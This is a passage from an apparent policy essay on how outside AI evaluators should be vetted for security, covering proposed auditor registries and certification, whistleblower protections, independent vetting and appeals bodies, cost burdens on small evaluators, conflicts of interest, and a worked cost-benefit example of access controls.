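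Charnock and colleagues describe the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, as setting "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system. They expect such standards to reduce the time labs and evaluators spend negotiating terms. A shared list of security duties would also reduce this time, especially if it included the checks required for each access level. For example, someone testing public models might need only an identity check.

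California legislators have proposed two forms of oversight. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require auditors who perform state-mandated AI audits to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct. SB 813 would let the state recognise private organisations that certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Enrolment could help a lab confirm that an auditor exists and has no record of complaints, but an intelligence service could enrol a front company. Certification is more about whether a model is safe than whether its tester is trustworthy.

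Contracts are therefore the main safeguard at present. They can require an evaluator to report a breach, delete data and accept an inspection, but they have to allow people to report wrongdoing. Tlaie and Farrell insist that confidentiality agreements must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An evaluator's employee who tells a regulator about a concealed danger is not spying, even if the disclosure breaks the same clause a spy would break.

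### Who decides who may test?

A lab that vets its own auditors can use security as an excuse to exclude critics. It could reject a researcher who has embarrassed it by citing a confidential concern, and the researcher couldn't disprove a reason they hadn't seen. Even if the lab vetted fairly, evaluators who depend on it for access might avoid hiring people it could dislike. Vetting would also give the lab private information about its auditors' debts and families, which could make them less independent.

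The lab can still reasonably expect to have someone's identity confirmed before giving them access to its systems, but an independent body could do the checking. That body could collect the information and tell the lab only whether the person had passed for a given level of access, and under what conditions. Rejected candidates would get reasons and could appeal to people who work for neither the lab nor the evaluator. If the body also published how many people each lab had refused after they passed, a habit of excluding critics would be easier to spot.

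A refusal is hard to appeal when it rests on secret intelligence. Britain has some experience of this through its Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which hears cases from officials and contractors who could not resolve a clearance decision with their own organisation, but not from job applicants. An appeals body for AI evaluators would have to cover applicants, because an unfair refusal would usually come before a first test. It might also need a cleared lawyer to challenge secret evidence on the person's behalf. That would be slow when access lasts a week, so people would have to pass vetting in advance and keep the result from one job to the next.

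*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes institutions that could take on this role: a program to accredit auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The proposal mainly concerns audit quality and independence, so vetting for espionage would be an addition. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and AVERI, which might gain from a system that recognised established evaluators.

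Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between a lab and an auditing firm, and use standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor. These rules were written for conflicts of interest, but they would also help against spies. A recruiter may pose as a client or future employer, and someone who already has to declare such offers has an ordinary reason to mention one.

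Fixed costs are a separate problem, since a large firm can spread a security programme over many clients and a three-person group can't. Accounting is a partial precedent. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for US public companies between 2001 and 2008, while Congress created an accounting oversight board and tightened the rules. They also found signs that these firms had been of lower quality than those that stayed, so the losses were not all bad. But a small AI evaluator may be small because it studies something unusual, and larger competitors may not offer a substitute.

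Large firms can have conflicts of interest that small ones lack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. If strict vetting made the work too expensive for anyone but consultancies, labs might have auditors with excellent security but good reasons to soften their criticism.

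Shared services would reduce the fixed costs, and matching the checks to each evaluator's level of access would reduce them further. A university group that only queries a public model has no secret information about it until it finds a flaw, so the group needs a safe way to report flaws more than it needs vetting. Labs could also pay for the checks through the independent body, which would prevent them from funding security for friendly evaluators while withholding it from critical ones.

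Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions and treat secure access as infrastructure that evaluation depends on. They want to limit what an attacker could reach without limiting what an evaluator can test. That is the right aim, but a control sometimes limits both, and then someone has to weigh the reduction in risk against the lost testing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside test has a 20% chance of finding a serious danger the lab missed and a 0.5% chance of leading to a damaging leak. Cancelling the test would make sense only if the leak were more than 40 times as harmful as leaving the danger undiscovered. If a no-export environment halved the chance of a leak but slowed the testers enough to cut their chance of finding the danger to 18%, it would prevent a leak in one test out of 400, but testers would miss an additional danger in one out of 50. Using it would make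 sense only if the leak were more than eight times as harmful as leaving the danger undiscovered.

For most black-box tests, a leak probably isn't much worse than a missed danger, because the evaluator doesn't hold the weights and the lab can repair a jailbreak. A leak matters more when the evaluator could copy the weights, since the lab can't recall a stolen model, so slow and intrusive controls are easiest to defend there. An expiring password takes a tester perhaps a few minutes, so it is worth having even if it prevents very little.
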